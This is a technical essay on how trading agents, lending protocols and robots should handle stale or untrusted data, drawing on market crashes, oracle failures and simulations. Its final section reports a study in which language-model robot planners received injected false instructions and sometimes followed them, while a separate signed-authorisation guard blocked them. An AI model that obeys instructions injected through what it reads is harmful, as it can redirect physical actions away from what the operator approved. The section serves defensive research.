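Suppose next that the agent knows its position, which is not a hedge, and can still send orders but expects to be without data for some time. It can pay to close now or hold and risk liquidation. In this invented example, the position is worth $1,000,000 and costs $3,000 to close. If the price moves 1% against the agent, the exchange liquidates the position, and the liquidation costs an extra $100,000. Volatility is 2% a day, and the price has no tendency to rise or fall.

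For a random walk that moves continuously, the chance of reaching a limit b within time T is

P(T) = 2 × [1 − Φ(b/(σ√T))],

where σ is the daily volatility, T is in days and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The factor of 2 comes from symmetry. Once the price reaches the limit, it is equally likely to end the period on either side of it. The chance of touching the limit is therefore twice the chance of ending beyond it.

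Closing has the lower expected cost when

$3,000 < $100,000 × P(T),

that is, when the chance of liquidation exceeds 3%.

| Length of outage | Chance of liquidation | Expected extra loss from holding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.05% | $50 |
| 1 hour | 1.4% | $1,400 |
| 76 minutes | 3% | $3,000 |
| 3 hours | 16% | $16,000 |
| 6 hours | 32% | $32,000 |

Closing pays for outages longer than about 76 minutes. Ordinary gains and losses don't enter the comparison because they average zero in this model.

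The agent could also close half of the position. If the collateral stays the same, the price can then move about 2% before liquidation, and the extra loss falls to $50,000. For a three-hour outage, closing half costs $1,500 plus an expected loss of about $230, which is less than closing everything and much less than holding. With these numbers, closing half is the cheapest of the three choices for outages between about one and five hours.

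The 76-minute threshold depends on assumptions that are least likely to hold in an emergency, including that the agent knows how long the outage will last, which it rarely does. If outages end at random, with the same chance in every minute, closing is worthwhile once their average length exceeds about 59 minutes. This threshold is lower because a few very long outages carry most of the risk.

The result is even more sensitive to volatility. The break-even time is inversely proportional to the square of volatility, so at 10% a day it is three minutes. In the earlier illustration, feeds failed more often in turbulent markets, and slightly more than half of all outages occurred in periods of 10% volatility. In that case, an agent that doesn't know which kind of period it is in should close its positions after four minutes.

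Turbulence also makes closing more expensive, which lengthens the break-even time. If the cost rises tenfold to $30,000, the break-even time at 10% volatility goes back up to 13 minutes. The formula also leaves out price jumps. A jump past the limit can cause immediate liquidation at a worse price than the calculation allows for.

### 10 October 2025: closing in a market without buyers

On 10 October 2025, crypto prices fell sharply after President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about a day. The data company Amberdata counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it in the 40 minutes from 20:50 UTC.

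The cost of closing rose just as traders most wanted to close. FTI Consulting found that the bitcoin on offer at the best prices shrank by more than 90% on key exchanges. The gap between buying and selling prices, normally a few hundredths of a per cent, exceeded 10% at the extremes. A trader who sells loses roughly half of that gap, so closing a $1,000,000 position would cost about $50,000 instead of the $3,000 assumed above. Closing would then be worthwhile only if the chance of liquidation were above one half.

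*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) measures how many traders were supplying these prices, using an effective number that gives little weight to small suppliers. The average across tokens fell from 8.7 at 18:00 UTC to 2.8 at 21:00, when 73% of tokens had fewer than three, and recovered to 6.9 by midnight. A program that closed all its positions at 21:00 would have traded at the worst moment of the evening, and would have found a much better market if it could have waited three hours.

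A misleading price caused some of the forced closures. USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. According to FTI Consulting, many products that accepted USDe as collateral valued it at Binance's own price. Thousands of accounts then appeared to have too little collateral, and Binance closed positions that would have stayed solvent if the collateral had been valued using prices from several exchanges. An agent can make the same mistake if it closes all its positions because one price source shows a crash.

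Exchanges also closed positions that were making money. Each futures contract has a long and a short side, so an exchange can't simply cancel a losing position. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 of collateral for a $10,000 long position, which the exchange liquidates if the price falls by 9%. If the price drops so abruptly that the exchange can sell only at 12% below the purchase price, the trader loses $1,200, and someone has to cover the $200 that the collateral doesn't. An insurance fund normally pays. When the fund runs out, or nobody will buy at a price that keeps the exchange solvent, the exchange closes the positions of profitable traders on the other side, which is called automatic deleveraging (ADL).

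Most exchanges rank accounts for auto-deleveraging (ADL) by percentage profit multiplied by leverage, the size of a position relative to its collateral (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, 2026). A short position with a 40% profit and leverage of 5 scores 2, and one with a 60% profit and leverage of 2 scores 1.2. The exchange closes the higher-scoring position completely before starting on the next. Chitra reports that ADL closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes that evening on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange.

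The ranking ignores hedges. Suppose a trader owns $1,000,000 of a token and has sold futures of the same value, so that price changes cancel out. In a crash, the futures show a large profit and move towards the front of the queue. If the exchange closes them, the trader is left holding a falling token without a hedge. According to a report by the exchange BitMEX, cited by The Defiant, this happened to many market makers, who withdrew from markets around the world in the following months. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns that losing one side of a hedge can lead to the liquidation of the rest.

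ADL also causes state loss. An agent that was offline during those 12 minutes could still have recorded a short position that the exchange had already closed. If it then tried to close both halves of its hedge, an ordinary order to buy back the futures would have opened a new long position in a falling market. A reduce-only order would have done nothing, because there was no short position left to reduce.

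Researchers disagree about how much ADL cost the traders whose positions it closed. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45 million and $51.7 million more of their profits than it needed to cover the shortfall. Campbell and colleagues object that the exchange reduces positions and does not confiscate profits, and that a position closed at a fair price costs its owner nothing at that moment. They cite an analysis by Jia and colleagues (2026), which found that the closed short positions turned out profitable because the exchange bought them back near the low. However, a trader who held a short position as a hedge still lost its protection when the exchange closed it. Campbell and colleagues propose partially reducing positions, starting with the accounts with the highest leverage, and adjusting the measure of leverage for hedges.

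### 28 November 2025: no market to close in

Closing positions was expensive in October, and seven weeks later it was impossible at CME Group, the world's largest operator of futures exchanges. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report that at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on 27 November, during the Thanksgiving holiday, CME told clients by email that its futures and options markets "have been halted". The cooling system had failed at the data centre near Chicago that houses its trading systems.

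Stock index futures fully reopened at 8:30 the next morning, and bonds, metals and currencies came back gradually, according to Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets*. Some traders still reported delays in contracts linked to US government bonds. The halt had lasted almost 11 hours from CME's first notice.

Traders had little chance to prepare. The data centre's owner, CyrusOne, first told its clients about the problem at 4:19 a.m. Central time on 27 November, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). That was more than 16 hours before the halt notice, but the clients were firms such as CME, not the people trading on the exchange.

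A trader with a futures position at CME could not close it there during the halt, even with a perfect record of the position and a working connection. Stop orders at the exchange could not fill either. The trader could only seek an offsetting position elsewhere. Asianet Newsable reported that CME's BrokerTec market in Europe stayed open, but it trades different products. An offsetting trade hedges the original position without closing it, so the trader has to unwind both once the market reopens. A program that closed its positions on reopening but had no record of the hedge would have left the hedge open.

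Substitutes were also harder to price. Live Bitcoin News, citing a Reuters interview, reported that the broker CMC Markets withdrew several commodity contracts and tried to price others from internal data, knowing this was riskier without CME's live feed.

A halt also changes the close-or-hold calculation. If liquidation depends on the halted market's own price, a move beyond the limit that reverses before the reopening does not trigger it. For the hypothetical position above, the chance of being beyond the limit after 10 hours and 49 minutes is about 23%, half what the formula gives for a market that stays open. But if the market reopens far beyond the limit, the exchange can liquidate only at the new price.

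Exchanges can also undo trades. Campbell and colleagues recall that the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading in March 2022 and cancelled trades that had already taken place. A trader who had closed a position through one of those trades would have held it again.

### When many agents sell at once

The close-or-hold calculation assumes that one trader's sale doesn't affect what others do. Wang and Saxena tested what happens when hundreds of agents sell at the same time. Their agents knew their positions and the current price, and sold in response to false news or falling prices. The experiment therefore tests the effect of closing positions, not how agents respond to missing data.

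The study first measured how three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) trade. Each model faced 108 market situations, three times each. In every situation it held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. The situations varied by stock, recent price change, whether the position was already losing money, and whether there was an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation.

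With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall.

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for one share with a constant true value of $100. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Each share sold moves the price by $0.0004 in a calm market and by up to five times as much in a turbulent one. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes, the delay the researchers measured in TradingAgents, a popular open-source design. The agents buy and sell with the probabilities measured in the first part, and an agent that sells does so in a single order. Each run lasts one simulated hour.

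One of three shocks starts after ten minutes: a fake headline, an outside trader's sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or an outside sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. The larger sale causes a crash about as large as the US "flash crash" of 2010. The table shows the deepest fall below $100 with 400 agents that trade like DeepSeek, averaged over 50 runs per entry.

| Controls | Fake headline | Outside sale | Outside crash |
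|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze on new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limits that halt an agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Without controls, the headline made the price fall by at least 5% in every run with 400 agents. In these runs, the agents sold 63% of their investors' shares at least 5% below the true value before the price recovered within minutes. The investors lost 5.2% of their holdings on average. With 100 agents, the headline caused a crash in only 2% of runs.

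The freeze is a fixed rule that works without a language model. If the price falls within a minute by more than three times its standard deviation in a calm market, the rule blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes. The limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%, but the agent keeps its shares. With these limits alone, the headline still caused 6% of runs to crash, because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3%.

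Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells the position at the same 3% threshold instead of halting the agent. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price collapsed by more than half. The first sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger other agents' stops, whose sales triggered more. The freeze did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the stop-loss and the freeze in place, the outside crash led to a collapse in all 150 runs. They conclude that a loss limit in a large population of agents should halt trading rather than sell positions.

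A simulated version of the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large shares gave little protection. The pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and pulled down the five-minute average price used to trigger it.

The freeze can interrupt normal trading because the agents' own orders can set it off. In an hour without any shock, it halted the 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. The freeze and limits together reduced the Gemini agents' trading from 9.8% of their holdings an hour to 4.1%. Much of this reduction came from the position cap, which blocked purchases. With a cap of 600 shares, trading returned to 9.8%.

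Wang and Saxena varied the number of value traders, the noise, the price impact and the mix of models. With 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in every run in all settings but one. In that setting, which may be the most realistic, each agent decided on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes. Only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed, but 97% crashed with 600. A deeper market needs proportionally more agents to cause a crash. With five times the depth, 1,500 agents were enough, which is about 1% of the accounts that Robinhood customers had opened for their own agents by September.

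The direction of the stop-loss collapse is more reliable than its size. If the 400 agents sold all their 120,000 shares in the same second, the price would fall by $48 at the model's calm rate. At the turbulent rate it would fall by more than the full $100, which is impossible. In a real market, the falling price would probably attract more buyers. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), which studies seven crypto crashes, calls its finding "subcritical branching" in its subtitle. In such a process, each forced sale sets off fewer than one further sale on average, so a chain of sales dies out unless new selling keeps it going. Forced sales can deepen a real crash without causing the runaway collapse seen in the simulation.

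The simulation also covers only one stock, and the probabilities for each market situation come from nine answers by each model. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the outside crash with DeepSeek agents stayed between about 16% and 18%. Results for the smaller outside sale varied much more. With 300 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the resample.

### What a halted investor still bears

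Halting is best for the simulated investors partly because the price returns to $100 after every false alarm and nobody has borrowed money. In the outside crash, the controls kept the fall to 9.2%. A trader with the tenfold leverage of Chitra's example would have reached the liquidation point at 9%, just before the recovery, while an investor who owned shares outright could have waited for the price to come back.

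Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news, with a permanent 8% fall in the share's value. Without controls, the agents oversold, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and limits, the price settled within 0.1% of its new value. The researchers infer that a halt does not trap investors in a falling share, but this is true only in comparison with holding the shares throughout. A halted investor with 300 shares still loses $2,400 of an original $30,000. The value also falls only once in the test, and if it kept falling, the investor would lose more.

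The case for closing is therefore strongest when the agent holds a single leveraged position in a busy, open market, may be offline all night, and has nobody to take over. One such sale hardly moves the price, so the simulated collapse isn't a reason to avoid it. Waiting can cause problems even without a crash. Perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, require regular payments between long and short holders, and other futures can expire while the agent is offline. Some positions, such as options sold without protection, can lose far more than the trader's collateral.

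The FCA's *Article 14 Business continuity arrangements* does not require firms to close their positions when they shut down an algorithm.

A designer who chooses closure can make it less dangerous by using reduce-only orders with a price limit and splitting the sale. When each of 200 simulated agents split its sale into four orders over one four-minute cycle, the headline no longer caused a crash in any run, but with 400 agents it still caused one in every run. An agent can't tell how many others are following the same rule, so the designer has to allow for them when setting the price limit.

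## Safety checks when their data cannot be trusted

The effect of skipping a safety check because its data are stale depends on whether the check is a guard or a trigger. A guard must pass before an action goes ahead. For example, a position limit blocks an order that is too large. A trigger starts an action, as a stop-loss does when it sells because the price has fallen to a set level. The instruction "skip any check whose data you don't trust" therefore fails open for guards, letting the action proceed unverified, and fails closed for triggers, so no action starts.

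Lending programs on blockchains use the same price for both kinds of check. A borrower deposits tokens as collateral and borrows other tokens against them. The program measures the safety of the loan by its health factor:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt.

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that the program counts. In a simple version, a guard refuses any new borrowing that would push the health factor below 1, and a trigger allows liquidation once the factor is below 1. An outside trader, the liquidator, can then repay debt and take collateral plus a bonus.

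Suppose a borrower has deposited 10 tokens worth $100 each and owes $700, and the threshold is 80%, so the health factor is 1.14. If the price feed wrongly shows $150, the guard lets the borrower raise the debt to $1,200 against collateral worth $1,000. If it wrongly shows $80, the health factor drops to 0.91 and a liquidator can seize collateral from a sound loan. When the price is in doubt, skipping the guard would let the borrower borrow any amount, while skipping the liquidation trigger would leave the loan alone, which does no harm unless the true price has also fallen.

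### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack became too high in manual flight with the flaps up. Boeing added it to meet regulations requiring the pilot's controls to become harder to pull as the aircraft nears a stall. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report of 2019, MCAS responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The captain moved it back with a switch on his control wheel. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS could act again, because the false reading had not changed. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all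 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, its left sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15.

Crews could stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser by cutting power to its motor. A Lion Air crew had done so the day before the first crash, with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but this did not reverse the movement MCAS had already made, and they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand at high speed. They appear to have restored the power, after which MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

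The US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved a redesign of MCAS in 2020. The software now compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also allows only one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limits the total effect of MCAS so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the control column. Disagreement between the sensors is enough reason to disable MCAS, even without identifying which one is wrong, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

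### When to act on a check despite bad data

The redesigned MCAS follows the "skip it" rule and is safer for it. Whether the rule suits another check depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the action is right in the true state. If acting wrongly costs W and failing to act when necessary costs M, then acting has the lower expected cost when

p > W/(W + M).

Suppose a wrong liquidation costs a borrower $5,000 and a missed one costs lenders $45,000. Liquidating is then better whenever p, the probability that liquidation is warranted, is above 10%. For a $10,000 withdrawal, suppose paying a thief costs $10,000 and delaying the rightful owner costs $50. The program should pay only if the probability that the requester is the rightful owner is above 99.5%.

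When data become unreliable, p, the probability that the danger is real, falls back to the agent's estimate without those data. A dangerously high angle of attack is rare in ordinary flight, so MCAS should not act when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree. In a market crash, however, many loans really are unsafe, and price feeds are also more likely to fail. A lending program that skips every liquidation during a feed failure may therefore leave its lenders with large losses.

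Missing data should itself set off some triggers. A watchdog is the clearest example, and halting a trading agent or alerting a person usually does little enough harm to justify acting on weak evidence. A stop-loss is harder to justify on weak evidence, because selling on a false price is expensive and many stop-losses acting together can worsen a crash.

Guards have exceptions too, mostly where they block a way out of danger. An electrically locked fire exit should unlock when the power fails, even though this lets anyone through. A trading program's limit on new orders should not stop it from cancelling old ones. Blocking every action can also cause harm later. BGD Labs, a developer of the large lending program Aave, says in a comment quoted on Goverland that pausing an asset on Aave blocks all actions, including repayments and liquidations. When the pause ends, borrowers who could not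 repay or add collateral face immediate liquidation. BGD Labs' remedy was a grace period after the pause, when the asset is usable again but liquidations involving it are still blocked.

### Four responses to untrusted data

| Response | What it does | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Uses the last known value | Nothing | The error can be any size |
| Block | Refuses every action until the data recover | Nothing | It also blocks actions that would reduce the danger |
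| Cautious bound | Assumes the worst value that the data allow | A reliable limit on the error | The limit may be too narrow in a crisis |
| Risk-reducing actions only | Allows repayment, for example, but not borrowing | Actions that reduce risk in every possible state | There may be none |

A guard that uses a cautious bound allows an action only if it would be safe in every state consistent with the data. In the running example, an agent that has lost the reply to its "sell 10" order holds between 0 and 10 contracts. If its limit is 15 contracts in either direction, it can buy 5 more, because its position will then be between 5 and 15. It can't buy 10, because its position might reach 20.

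A price has no such fixed range, so the designer has to estimate one. If the last price was $100 two hours ago and volatility is 5% a day, two standard deviations are about 2.9%. The borrowing check should then value the collateral at about $97, the low end of the range, to avoid lending too much against it. The liquidation check needs a separate price of about $103, the high end, because a low price could make the program seize someone's collateral unnecessarily.

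### When the agent can't tell which action reduces risk

Allowing only risk-reducing actions works well for loans because some actions reduce risk whatever the price. Repaying debt always raises the health factor, since debt is the denominator, and adding collateral never lowers it. A program can therefore accept both without a price feed. It does need prices to judge an exchange of one kind of collateral for another, which can raise or lower the health factor depending on the prices of both.

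An order from the trading agent fails the check if it would increase the position in any possible state. If the agent cannot tell whether it holds 10 contracts or none, every ordinary order fails, because buying would add to a position of 10 and selling would open a short position if it holds none. The rule "only reduce risk" then stops all ordinary trading. A reduce-only order still passes, because the exchange checks it against its own record of the position.

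However, the agent can reduce its position without reversing it even if it knows only the position's sign and minimum size. For example, if it knows that it holds at least 5 contracts, it can sell 5 without going short.

Knowing a trading position's exact size is not enough if the position is half of a hedge, because closing it can increase risk. For robots, which actions are safe depends on the physical situation. Releasing the gripper reduces risk if it is crushing someone's hand but increases risk if it is holding a heavy load above them. A designer who writes "risk-reducing actions only" has to list the actions and the conditions under which each reduces risk, then check whether the robot can still verify those conditions after losing state information.

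### How a program checks a blockchain price feed

A program on a blockchain can't look up a price on the internet, so it relies on an oracle, a service that writes outside data to the blockchain. Chainlink, a widely used oracle, runs networks whose computers, called nodes, collect prices and publish a combined value.

The feed does not publish every price change. According to Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model*, an update starts when the outside price has moved away from the published one by more than the deviation threshold, or when a set time, called the heartbeat, has passed since the last update. Chainlink's *Data Feeds* lists thresholds from 0.25% to 2% for feeds on Ethereum.

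If a price feed with a 0.5% threshold and a one-hour heartbeat last published $2,000, a rise to $2,009 doesn't trigger an update, because the change is only 0.45%. If the feed is working, 50 minutes without an update therefore means that the price has stayed within about $10 of $2,000. If the feed stopped just after its last update, the price could have moved by any amount, and the program can't distinguish the two cases until the hour is up. Multiplying two such feeds, for example to convert a price into another currency, roughly doubles the possible error.

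The program reading the feed must check the age of each answer itself. Each answer comes with the time of its last update, and Chainlink advises programs to pause or switch to another mode if the update is too old. It warns that some heartbeats last several hours. The right limit can also change. Chainlink's *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (2026) announced changes to nine feeds on one network, including those for bitcoin and ether. A program that still used the old heartbeat as its age limit would have accepted answers that were overdue under the new settings.

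A second check compares the price with reasonable limits. Chainlink's contracts contain a minimum and maximum answer, but most feeds no longer use them, and Chainlink leaves each application to choose its own limits.

### Venus and the collapse of LUNA

In May 2022, the lending program Venus kept accepting the token LUNA as collateral at a price about ten times too high. A computer program created growing quantities of LUNA to support a second token, UST, which was meant to stay at one dollar. Fortune (2022) reports that the number of LUNA tokens grew from a few hundred million to 6.9 trillion. The price of LUNA fell from $119 to almost nothing in little more than a month.

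According to Venus Protocol's own account, Chainlink's LUNA feed hit a price floor at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May and stopped at $0.107. Venus left its LUNA market open. The team noticed the discrepancy four hours later, when LUNA traded at about $0.01, and paused the whole program at about 15:15, almost six hours after the feed stopped.

In the meantime, anyone could buy LUNA at the market price and borrow against it at the old one. According to the first official statement, quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*, two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA, which Venus valued at more than $24 million, and borrowed about $13.5 million. The tokens were worth $2.3 million at $0.01 each. Subtracting this from the loans leaves $11.2 million, which probably explains the $11 million in the headline. Venus later put the shortfall at about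 $14.2 million across three accounts.

The borrowing guard ran and passed every time. A missing price might have stopped it with an error, but it accepted the stale price as it would any other number. The stale price of $0.107 also made the loans appear sound, so the liquidation trigger failed too.

An age limit would probably have reduced the loss. With a one-hour limit, the program would have blocked borrowing against LUNA from about 10:20, three hours before anyone noticed. But this depends on how the feed failed. Venus says Chainlink suspended it, while Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*, an article in an anonymous trade outlet, says the feed had a hard-coded minimum price of $0.10. An age check will catch a feed that stops updating at its minimum, but if the feed keeps publishing the minimum with a new timestamp, only a check on the value can catch the error, such as one that rejects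 any price close to the floor. A cautious bound based on normal volatility would have been useless, because LUNA lost about 90% of its value in those four hours.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt* reports that attackers exploited the same feed to empty a smaller lender, Blizz Finance, of about $8.3 million, and that Blizz had no reserve fund and did not intend to reopen.

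Venus planned to add alerts, a second price feed to use when the first one fails, and an automatic pause for a single market if no second feed is available. According to ForkLog, it planned to resume on 16 May with its price feeds off. Users would be able to deposit and repay, which a lending program can safely accept without a price, but they could not borrow or be liquidated.

### Waiting after a network outage

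Prices can also become misleading when a whole network stops. Many lending programs run on layer-2 networks, which are faster blockchains that record their results on a main chain such as Ethereum. A service called the sequencer puts the transactions in order. If it fails, most users can't repay loans or add collateral. When it returns, the price may have moved so far that liquidators can seize their collateral before they have a chance to respond. Chainlink's *L2 Sequencer Uptime Feeds* describes a way to give them time:

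1. Chainlink's nodes monitor the sequencer, with a new check every 30 seconds on the Arbitrum network. When its status changes, they send a message that sets a flag to 1 for "down" or 0 for "up" and records the time.
2. If the sequencer is down, the message waits in a queue on the main chain. After the restart, the network processes it before any later transaction, so the lending program sees that there was an outage.
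3. Once the flag returns to 0, the program refuses to use prices until a grace period has passed. The example code uses one hour.
4. The program then reads the latest price.

The example code ignores the price's timestamp in the fourth step, so it checks for an outage but not for the price's age. Chainlink marks the code as unaudited and unfit for production, and a developer who copied it would need to add the age check.

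The uptime flag needs different treatment from a price because it changes only when the sequencer's status does. Zellic's *Incorrect L2 sequencer uptime feed integration*, an audit finding, describes a program that applied an age check to the flag. After a long period without outages, the program treated the flag as stale and switched to its fallback price source. If nobody had set up a fallback, the function returned a price of 0. A program that takes 0 as a real price would value the collateral at nothing. Venus, by contrast, had set the LUNA and UST prices to 0 on purpose to restrict accounts in those markets.

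The flag can also miss a problem. BGD Labs' *BGD. Operational oracles update* explains that the flag did not change when one network slowed under heavy load, because the total downtime was short. To limit false alarms, the flag changes only after minutes of trouble, but borrowers may still be unable to repay while the network is congested.

Aave used such a flag for years and has now dropped it. Its older rule, described in *Technical maintenance proposals*, paused borrowing and liquidations for a limited time after an outage so that users could repay or add collateral. Liquidators could still close a loan during the pause if its health factor fell below 0.95. With a liquidation threshold of 80%, a loan at that limit has a debt equal to 84% of its collateral, so the exception applied before lenders would lose money. But the program calculated the health factor from the current feed price,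 so it was only as reliable as that price.

BGD Labs' *[ARFC] BGD. Aave v3.7* proposed removing both pauses. It argued that each network reported outages in its own way, which made the checks hard to maintain and caused false positives that could block necessary liquidations. According to Aave's current documentation, borrowing and liquidation no longer depend on the sequencer in version 3.7, though some installations may still run the older version.

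Chainlink's advice protects borrowers from liquidation after an outage they couldn't prevent, while Aave's change protects lenders from a false outage signal that blocks the liquidation of bad loans. The better choice depends on how often the signal is wrong and how quickly collateral stops covering the loans. BGD Labs' case for removing the pauses is strongest for liquidations. Removing the pause on new borrowing is harder to justify on safety grounds alone, because a false signal there only delays borrowers.

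### Aave, March 2026: a price cap that was too low

In March 2026, a safety mechanism on Aave caused liquidations that should not have happened. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that the liquidations affected 34 accounts.

The collateral was wstETH, a token whose value in a related token, stETH, rises slowly as it earns rewards. An attacker who made the exchange rate jump could borrow too much against wstETH, so Aave capped the rate. The cap was a previously recorded reference rate plus the maximum growth allowed since then. By March, the reference rate was more than a year old.

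On 10 March, new software from Chaos Labs, the risk manager that ran this oracle, made its first update. The reference rate needed to rise by 6.1% to match its value a week earlier, but the contract allowed a rise of only 3% every three days. The update raised the rate by the permitted 3% but moved its reference date forward in full. The new reference rate was 1.03/1.061, or about 97%, of what it should have been, with only a week's growth allowance to make up the difference. The cap was about 1.1939, below the market rate of about 1.228, and Aave used the cap as the price.

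Many of the affected borrowers were using a mode that allows larger loans between closely related assets, so a small price error was enough to expose them to liquidation. For example, a borrower with wstETH worth 100 ether, a debt of 93 ether and a threshold of 95% would have a health factor of 1.02. The 2.85% price cut reported in *Post-Mortem* would lower it to 0.99. Liquidators closed positions containing about 10,938 wstETH and gained about 499 ether. Aave's lenders lost nothing, and the organisations that manage Aave arranged to compensate the borrowers.

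Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* blames a mismatch between the company's software and the contract, which arose only because the reference rate was so old. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* blames the software, because the contract's limit was fixed and public. It argues that a simulation, or a comparison of the new cap with the live rate, would have caught the error before the update. Chaos Labs has since said it will add such a comparison.

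The low price was cautious for the borrowing guard but dangerous for the liquidation trigger. Members of Aave's forum asked for a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after an unusual drop in the reported rate. Chaos Labs replied that this could interfere with the cap, which must sometimes be below the live rate to reject a manipulated price. That is a good reason to apply the cap to new borrowing but a weaker reason to apply it to liquidations. If liquidations used the uncapped rate, someone who can inflate the rate could keep an unsafe loan open. They could not use the inflated rate to borrow more, so lenders' losses would be limited to existing loans.

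An earlier Aave proposal, *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian*, did separate the two. It followed USDe's fall on Binance in the October 2025 crash and would have frozen USDe markets under severe stress to limit new exposure. The freeze mechanism would not have set liquidation prices. A critic in the same discussion objected that the overall design mixed supplying data with making decisions about risk. The objection is reasonable if one operator does both, since a single error could then distort the price and disable the response to it.

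### Attackers who cut off the data

An attacker who knows how a safety check responds to missing data can cut off the data to cause that response, whereas natural failures don't depend on how the check responds.

| Response to missing data | Who gains from cutting them off |
|---|---|
| A guard lets the action through | Someone the guard would have stopped, such as a borrower with worthless collateral |
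| A guard blocks the action | Someone who wants the system to stop, such as a competitor |
| A trigger does not act | Someone it would have acted against, such as a borrower close to liquidation |
| A trigger acts anyway | Someone who profits from the action, such as a liquidator |

Attackers can exploit any response, so a designer has to compare what they could gain from each. Failing open can lose everything the guard protects, as happened to Blizz, while failing closed usually causes a delay. Blocking is therefore better for most guards, but a delay can do serious harm when a trader needs to complete a hedge or a hospital robot is carrying urgent medicine.

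Limiting the amount of new lending reduces both the losses from staying open and the disruption to borrowers from shutting down. Suppose a lending program accepts up to $10,000 of new loans an hour while its price feed is in doubt. An attacker who exploited it for six hours, about as long as Venus stayed open, could take at most $60,000. Small borrowers could keep using the program, although an attacker could still block them by using up the limit. The limit has to apply to the whole program rather than to each account, because an attacker can open many accounts.

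Attackers who can falsify data have more options than those who can only block it. According to LlamaRisk, on 2 March 2026 an attacker forced the liquidation of 27 borrowers with about $10.9 million of debt on a LlamaLend lending market. The attacker first made a large trade that pushed every loan into partial liquidation, then made the loans fail their health check by raising the oracle price of the collateral. A higher collateral price normally makes a loan safer, so a rule that treated only low prices as dangerous for borrowers would have missed this attack.

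### AuthGuard-R: blocking with a few exceptions

Robots that take plans from a language model need guards that still work when someone deceives the model. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a guard that blocks ordinary actions when state information is stale and keeps a short list of emergency actions.

Before a mission, the human operator approves and digitally signs a list of permitted actions, objects, places and limits, with an expiry time. The language model proposes each action, and a conventional program compares it with the signed list and the robot's current state. A separate check tests for physical dangers such as collisions. The robot acts only if both checks pass. A sign on a wall that reads "deliver to Room 103" may lead the model to propose that room, but it can't change the destination on the signed list.

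The authorisation check fails closed, meaning that it rejects an ordinary action if the state is stale, a field is missing or the checking program produces an error. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn against a hidden way of failing open, in which the controller carries out the model's raw command because the checking program has crashed. To prevent this, every command must pass through the check before it reaches the motors.

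A robot that rejects everything may be stuck in a dangerous place, so operators can authorise emergency actions in advance under a separate policy. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Each would have narrow conditions on the robot's state.

In 240 trials, two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, received false instructions meant to change their missions. The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. Claude followed the false instruction in about 20% of its trials and Qwen in about 72%, which supports keeping the decision to authorise an action outside the model. In a separate test, the system blocked 11 hand-made attacks and accepted all seven legitimate actions.

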